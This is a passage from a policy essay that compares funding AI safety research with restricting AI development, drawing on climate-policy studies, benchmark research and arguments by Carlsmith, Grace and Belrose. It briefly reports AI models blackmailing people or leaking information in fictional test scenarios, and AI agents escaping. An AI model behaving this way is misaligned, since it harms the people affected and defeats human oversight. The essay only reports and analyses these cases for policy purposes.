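The effect was not statistically significant in either repeat of the first test, but it appeared in most of the other tests. It was absent when the nudge concerned retirement savings, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. The policy school's graduates were no more resistant to the effect than the public, although over half had worked on public policy.

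In the last experiment, 60 per cent supported the tax when the nudge came first. When the researchers also explained that the nudge would do little about emissions, support for the tax rose to 72 per cent, and the nudge stayed about as popular. This is encouraging for anyone who wants both policies. Advocates of AI safety grants could likewise explain how small the grants are.

The effect may be weaker for AI. A carbon tax raises people's own bills, which gives them a reason to welcome a painless alternative, while most of the direct cost of a release rule would fall on companies. This reasoning doesn't apply to legislators, who would have to face those companies' lobbyists. The AI Policy Institute's poll looks similar, since far fewer voters chose a ban when the alternative was guardrails, but respondents had to pick one policy. Researchers could easily repeat the carbon tax design with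 a safety research budget and a release rule.

Companies can also use safety research as an argument for delay. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes companies claiming both that safety tests are rigorous enough to base voluntary commitments on and that the science is too new for binding rules, so governments should pay to develop it. Anthropic made the second claim about SB 1047, writing that the science's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Each new research programme can then support both claims.

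Yew and Judge do not say that the research is useless or that companies fund it in bad faith. Their evidence is mostly what companies and governments have written, so it shows that companies used the argument but not that it changed any votes. Anthropic also asked for liability in the same letter, and by late 2026 it wanted a law that could block unsafe models. The argument that the science is immature should weaken as the science improves, though a company that wants no rules can keep asking for more research.

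An institute's design can encourage this kind of delay. In Germany, interest groups want a planned AI safety institute to be clearly separate from the regulators, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. As in Britain, separation may win companies' cooperation. But unless a regulator has to act on the institute's findings, ministers can point to its work without ever limiting a model.

### Can funding build support for restriction?

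Climate policy also offers the best case that funding helps. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015) that governments should subsidise green industries before they tax carbon. Subsidies help solar and wind companies grow, and those companies then lobby for a carbon price because it makes their competitors' energy more expensive. Meckling said that "the more green industries form or expand, the stronger the coalitions" for cutting emissions become (CITRIS, *How to beat the climate crisis?*).

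The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, later called this a "green spiral" and added that investment makes clean technology cheaper, which lowers the cost of stricter rules. Subsidies can also win over some opponents. For example, carmakers have long sided with fossil fuel companies, but some will accept climate targets if the government helps pay for new factories.

This evidence comes from the history of climate policies, so it is closer to real politics than an online experiment. But it can't rule out that places willing to subsidise solar power were already more willing to tax carbon. It also doesn't contradict the nudge experiments, because a subsidy creates a new industry of companies with money at stake and a nudge doesn't.

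Safety funding could build support for restricting AI if it created anyone who would profit from restriction. A safety laboratory does not sell a substitute for a frontier model the way a solar company sells a substitute for coal. The closest equivalent is a company that tests or audits models, because a law requiring audits would bring it customers. Suppose a law made ten developers buy a $5 million audit every year. The auditors would share $50 million in annual revenue, half of what Leading the Future had at launch, and could spend only a little of it on lobbying. They would also have good reason to oppose a pause, because they would have fewer new models to audit.

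Safety funding may help more by producing experts and campaigners. The Center for AI Safety's political arm helped write SB 1047, and Britain's institute advised Burnham before his speech on human control. Research could also make compliance cheaper, since a law can require a test much more easily once a reliable one exists. But these effects are slow. Building an industry or a profession takes years, while Amodei feared in September that dangerous agents might be only 6 to 12 months away.

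The climate evidence therefore suggests only that grants are most likely to build support for later rules when they fund auditors and independent testers, and most likely to weaken it when ministers present them as a solution.

### Safety research that improves the product

Companies may also accept safety funding because some of it pays for work they want anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure anything besides general ability. The title refers to presenting a more capable model as a safer one.

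They began with a table B of the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, adjusted so that every test had the same average and spread. They then found the single weighting of the tests, called the first principal component or PC₁, along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Each model's capability score was

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

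Finally, they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means they are reversed. They treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **ETHICS** | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
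| **TruthfulQA** | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| **MT-Bench** | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| **Discrim-Eval** | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| **Calibration error** | Is confident only when it is usually right | 20% |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| **Sycophancy** | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −67% |

A developer could improve its scores on the first three benchmarks by training a larger model, so a grant for raising them may buy an improvement that customers would have paid for. More capable models did worse on the last two. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would track capability, and they warned that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. They studied only benchmarks, so their results do not show what share of safety money goes to work that companies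 would do anyway.

Those models are now old, but later work on AI agents also separates safety from capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more completed more customer service tasks, with a correlation of 60 per cent. They were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44 per cent between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour. That correlation weakened to −16 per cent with 40 models, so the results don't show that smarter models are generally more dangerous. But they give no reason to expect this kind of safety to improve by itself.

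The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack. Another review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), finds that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than general progress would have. Funding such training can therefore produce safety improvements that capability gains alone would not.

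Even so, many of the tests that researchers produce are easy for a company to accept, because a developer can prepare for a known test, pass it and advertise the result. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent covered only known risks defined in advance. Only two tested for wholly unforeseen behaviour.

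Safety funding is probably acceptable partly because it constrains companies so little, though some research constrains them more than others. Research that improves a chatbot's score helps to sell the product. A finding that a model blackmails people could mean months of repairs for its developer, but companies still accept such research because no law obliges them to delay a release over it. If Congress let regulators block a model based on such findings, the companies that now welcome the research might lobby over who does it and how much money they get.

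## Should political acceptability decide which policy to pursue?

Small grants for AI safety usually pass and strict rules usually fail, so it seems sensible for advocates to ask for grants. The reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. Advocates should pursue the measure that lowers risk most for the effort they put in.
2. A measure lowers risk only if somebody adopts it.
3. Governments and donors are more likely to adopt safety funding than restriction.
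4. Therefore, advocates should pursue safety funding.

Being more politically acceptable doesn't make funding the right policy to pursue. A town council will approve sandbags more readily than a dam, but that does not settle which one a town on a flood plain should campaign for. The argument also needs the premise that funding's better chance of adoption outweighs any extra protection restriction would give.

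The first premise is reasonable, although it matters most to people who have to choose. A campaign group with ten employees may have to pick one measure, while a senator can vote for both. The premise also leaves out whether the public would consent to the measure.

The second premise is only roughly true, because failed proposals have effects too. SB 1047 never became law, but its veto led to the expert report that shaped SB 53. The fight may also have helped opponents of AI rules organise.

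Good evidence supports the third premise, but only for small sums, and the local votes on data centres show that some restrictions also pass easily. The chance of adoption depends more on the particular measure than on whether it is funding or a restriction.

### An invented example

Suppose a campaign for safety funding has a 90 per cent chance of success, and the funding would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. A campaign for restriction has a 5 per cent chance, but the restriction would cut the risk by 5 points. These numbers are invented, as are the backlash figures in the last row.

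| | Chance of adoption | Cut in risk if adopted | Expected loss from backlash | Expected cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | 90% | 0.2 points | None | 0.18 points |
| **Restriction** | 5% | 5 points | None | 0.25 points |
| **Restriction, with possible backlash** | 5% | 5 points | 20% × 0.5 = 0.1 points | 0.15 points |

Without a backlash, restriction is better than funding if its chance of adoption is above 3.6 per cent (0.18 ÷ 5). If the attempt has a 20 per cent chance of provoking a backlash that adds 0.5 points of risk, restriction becomes the worse option, and its chance of adoption would have to exceed 5.6 per cent to be better than funding.

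Nobody can reliably tell a 3 per cent chance in politics from a 6 per cent one, so a calculation like this can't settle the matter. But it shows that a low chance of adoption is not enough to rule out restriction, and that the chance of a backlash can matter as much as the chance of success.

The totals are also the wrong thing to compare when an advocate is deciding what to do next. In a 2026 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, writes that what matters is "the expected value of marginal effort, not the overall probability of success".

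Suppose another $1 million of campaigning would raise the chance of adopting funding from 90 to 91 per cent, or of adopting restriction from 5 to 5.5 per cent. Spending it on funding would lower expected risk by 0.002 points, while spending it on restriction would lower it by 0.025 points, over 12 times as much. The next million could therefore reduce risk more if spent on restriction, even if restriction has the lower total expected benefit. But if the extra campaigning for restriction also raised the chance of a backlash from 20 to 25 per cent, the whole gain would disappear.

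The answer also depends on who is choosing. A machine-learning researcher may achieve more by doing research than by working on legislation, while the opposite may be true of a former congressional aide. A donor can fund research directly without a political campaign, though the shortage of good researchers limits how much the extra money can buy.

### Acceptability can change

People often call a halt to AI development infeasible, which could mean impossible or just unlikely. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose a categorical test for the first sense and a comparative test for the second.

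*Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert, 2017) connects the two senses to two kinds of obstacle. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule out an outcome. Soft constraints, such as political culture and economic institutions, make it less likely but can change over time. The obstacles to a law on AI releases are soft, so anyone who calls such a law infeasible is estimating its probability and should say roughly what that probability is.

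Gilabert gives the example of strikers who must choose between demanding a 10 per cent raise, which they would very probably get, and a 20 per cent raise, which they probably would not. They should settle for 10 per cent if they are very poor, but demanding 20 per cent is easier to defend if they can afford to lose. The choice is awkward for AI safety advocates, because a grant they are likely to win would do little to protect anyone if it left most of the risk in place.

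An outcome can also be infeasible because nobody tries to bring it about. In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, Wiens criticises theories on which feasibility depends only on how likely people are to succeed if they try. For example, a legislator might have the votes for an AI bill but never introduce it for fear of a super PAC. The bill would count as feasible on such a theory, even though the fear is a real obstacle.

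Gilabert thinks that people who cannot reach a goal now may have a duty to make it easier to reach later. In AI policy, this could mean drafting bills before a majority supports them. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had published a draft in June, so they were able to introduce the bill days after OpenAI's agents escaped. The escape probably did more than advocacy to change the politics, but Congress would have taken longer to respond without a draft.

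The history of technology also gives some reason to think acceptability can change. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and some medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Most of the thirty or so countries that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up.

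These cases show that restraint is possible, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is for AI. Countries gave up some weapons programmes partly because of the cost, and an unfinished nuclear weapon brings in no money to cover it. AI companies use revenue from each new model to help pay for the next.

When Grace wrote the essay in 2022, even people who feared that AI would cause human extinction tended to dismiss the idea of slowing it down. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technological progress. By the end of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies had asked for limits. Byrnes has been right so far about a national law in the United States, but the opinions of 2022 were a poor guide to what people would accept in 2026.

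### Acceptable to voters or to companies

Anyone estimating how politically acceptable a measure is has to weigh a company's opposition by the company's influence. But that opposition is not a moral reason to drop the measure in the way that most voters' opposition might be.

Most voters seem to want binding safety rules for AI, while most of the largest developers opposed SB 1047. An advocate who drops every measure the industry dislikes gives a few companies a veto over rules meant to protect everyone else, and teaches them that opposition works.

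Companies' objections can still be worth hearing. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, found a flaw in SB 1047's self-certification rule. Legislators should fix such errors no matter who points them out. An objection that a rule is expensive deserves less deference, particularly if the objecting company would keep the profits while the public carried the risk.

Voters prefer binding conditions to a halt, so advocates of a halt still have to persuade the public as well as the companies.

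### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model in which weak safety regulation can do harm. Advocates often accept a weaker rule to get something passed, and usually assume that it will do no harm.

The model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and brings it to safety level β₀. A second company, the adapter, turns it into a product for a particular use and can raise its safety further, to β₁. Safer products earn more revenue, and the developer gets a share δ of it. Their profits are

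developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

adapter's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how quickly the cost of safety rises for each company. The developer moves first and can predict how the adapter will respond.

The table uses the paper's example, in which r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and assumes the companies split the revenue equally.

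| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| **Adapter must reach 0.49** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| **Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because that makes the final product worth more. Once the law requires the adapter to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave it all to the adapter. The adapter barely breaks even, so it stops at the legal minimum, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would be without the rule.

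Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind will backfire whenever costs have this form and both companies get a share of the revenue. Such a rule sets a minimum below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. Stronger rules on both companies can make the product safer and raise both profits, because each company can then count on the other to invest in safety. That may be another reason some companies ask for regulation.

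The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that regulators can measure it on a single scale and that companies always obey the rule. None of these assumptions fits catastrophic risk very well, since the victims may not be customers and nobody can yet measure the risk reliably. The model also doesn't predict that SB 53 will backfire, because that law applies to the developers.

It applies better to the British government's preference for leaving most AI systems to the regulators of the industries that use them. If those regulators set low standards and nobody regulated the developers, the developers might leave safety to their customers. A weakened rule is therefore most worrying when legislators have removed the duties of the company best placed to prevent the harm.

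### What governments may ask citizens to pay

Acceptability also matters apart from a policy's chance of success, because democratic governments should not impose heavy burdens that their citizens reject. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They think such policies are open to moral objections as well as practical ones.

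Shulman and Thornley object to one argument for preventing catastrophes, which holds that losing all future generations would be so bad that almost any sacrifice today would be worth a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges, or hold back technologies that posed very small risks. Because most citizens would reject such policies, Shulman and Thornley instead recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on what people would pay to lower their own risk of death.

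They describe a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. After discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, so the package still passes the test easily.

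AI safety and governance work accounts for up to $10 billion of the cost, or $1 billion a year, about 100 times what Congress allowed for the US safety institute in 2026. The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest number because it was judged rather than measured, but the package would still pass if the true figure were about a third lower.

Shulman and Thornley include AI safety research in the package and list slowing down technology among the burdens that citizens might reject. This seems to favour funding, but their test doesn't rule out restriction, because it compares costs with benefits and both can be large. By the same arithmetic, a rule that cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans, roughly a fifth of a year's national output, and would pass if the delay it caused cost less than that.

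Consent also matters when governments do nothing. Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe never agreed to the risk, and polls suggest that many want their governments to limit it. A government that respects public consent therefore has reason to avoid an open-ended halt that voters reject, but also to pass the binding conditions that most voters support.

### The case for slowing down

Grace's main complaint is that AI safety researchers applied a double standard. They were willing to spend decades on the extremely hard technical problem of making superintelligence safe, but dismissed slowing AI down because it would be hard to coordinate. Grace thinks they should be equally ambitious about both problems, and tentatively concludes that slowing down is worth trying.

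The usual objection is that a country that slows down will lose to one that does not. Grace uses a simple game to show that this isn't always a reason to race. Each side that builds advanced AI loses 1 unit. A side that builds alone also takes 10 units from the other, but if either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both sides lose 10 units instead. The table lists your side's expected result first and the other side's second.

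| | Other side waits | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **You build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

You do better by building if the other side builds (−6 instead of −10) and by waiting if it waits (0 instead of −1). Each side therefore wants to copy the other, so believing that the rival will never slow down can itself cause a race.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous each side thinks AI is. With these payoffs, a side that puts the chance of catastrophe below 45 per cent should build AI regardless of what the other does, and a side that puts it above 90 per cent should never build it. Grace made up the numbers and notes that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the expense of building AI, which would make waiting attractive at much lower risk.

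But Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race anyway. President Trump may be an example, since he described superintelligence as a race that America was winning. An international slowdown therefore probably depends on persuading governments that the risk is real before negotiating about who waits.

### The case for a complete halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith describes their position, people are not intelligent enough to make superintelligence safe, so governments should stop its development and use the time to enhance human intelligence. The enhanced people could then work on making superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the effort required to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion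 in today's money.

If they are right that current researchers cannot solve the problem, funding's 0.2-point benefit in the invented example falls to zero, and even a 1 per cent chance of a halt is better than guaranteed funding that achieves nothing. Telling them that a halt is politically unrealistic therefore does little good, because the disagreement is mostly about whether technical research can work.

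Carlsmith doubts that anyone should be so confident that it can't, and thinks abandoning technical work would be a mistake. He also expects the proposed alternative to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to invent the enhancements and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research.

A halt that long would be very hard to enforce. Governments can watch large data centres, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developers' computing power could match their paused models in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

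These figures may be too pessimistic, since a halt would also slow the research that makes training more efficient. On these figures, a halt still looks much easier to sustain for a few years than for decades. The comparison with the Second World War is also imperfect, because the Allies mobilised on that scale when the danger was already obvious, while a halt would have to begin before the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

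### How a pause could backfire

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) argues that advocates compare the status quo with an ideal pause, when they should compare it with the pause real governments would impose. A realistic pause would probably leave out some countries and would not stop chips from improving. Careless researchers could move abroad or work remotely for foreign laboratories, and countries outside the pause would try to get ahead.

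Better chips would also make the end of the pause dangerous. Belrose assumes that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years. After a ten-year pause, developers would get 16 times as much for their money, and might suddenly build models far more capable than any studied before. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a similar worry that a pause would lead to a sudden jump instead of gradual progress, which gives people time to correct mistakes.

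This is a serious objection to a long pause on training alone, but a much weaker one to the 60- to 90-day waits that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026. At Belrose's rate, three months of chip improvements would give developers only about 7 per cent more computing power for their money.

A pause could also harm safety research. Belrose thinks researchers learn by testing their ideas on real models, and that alignment research went badly before 2020 because they had no capable models to study. But a pause that began in late 2026 would still let them study models much stronger than GPT-4, the best available when Belrose wrote. Belrose also thought alignment was going well, which is harder to believe after the Hugging Face attack.

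Belrose's last objection is that enforcing a pause, even one that every country joined, might take a world authority so powerful that it could become a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith shares some of this concern, especially about plans that rely on one country's military dominance. He is less worried about national rules, because a regulator can block a dangerous model without owning any models, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them.

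### Why time and research need each other

Carlsmith supports both technical research and what he calls capability restraint. He prefers a system of repeated checks to one long pause. Developers would have to show that each new stage was safe before starting it, and the standards could change as researchers learned more or as less careful projects caught up.

Carlsmith also gives a rough rule for when to stop waiting. If safe superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths and all other threats to human survival, each year of delay exposes a living person to about a 0.75 per cent chance of death, and civilisation to perhaps a 0.1 per cent chance of some other catastrophe. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks the first few years would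 easily meet this standard, but later ones might not.

How much a year of delay lowers the risk depends largely on the research people do during it. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and developing safeguards takes 600 researcher-years. With 100 researchers, the safeguards would take six years, two years too long. They would still be a year late if the AI were delayed by a year, or if funding for 20 more researchers cut the work to five years. Doing both would get the safeguards finished in time.

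In a case like this, ranking the two measures by their separate benefits is a mistake, because each would look worthless alone. They don't always depend on each other, since either a two-year delay or 50 more good researchers would be enough by itself. Both are needed most when the delay is short and researchers are scarce, which seems to be roughly the situation in 2026.

The two measures also affect each other's design. A rule that blocks a model until it is safe needs a reliable safety test, which researchers have to develop. A rule that stops safety researchers from working with the most capable models can make their research less useful. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow. This would require a lot of computing power during the delay, so lawmakers would have to leave room for safety work in any limit on computing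 power.

Advocates of restriction have another reason to support safety funding now. Training researchers and building laboratories takes years, while a crisis could make a delay politically possible within weeks. If the delay lasted only a year or two and hiring started only once it began, much of that time would be lost to training and construction.
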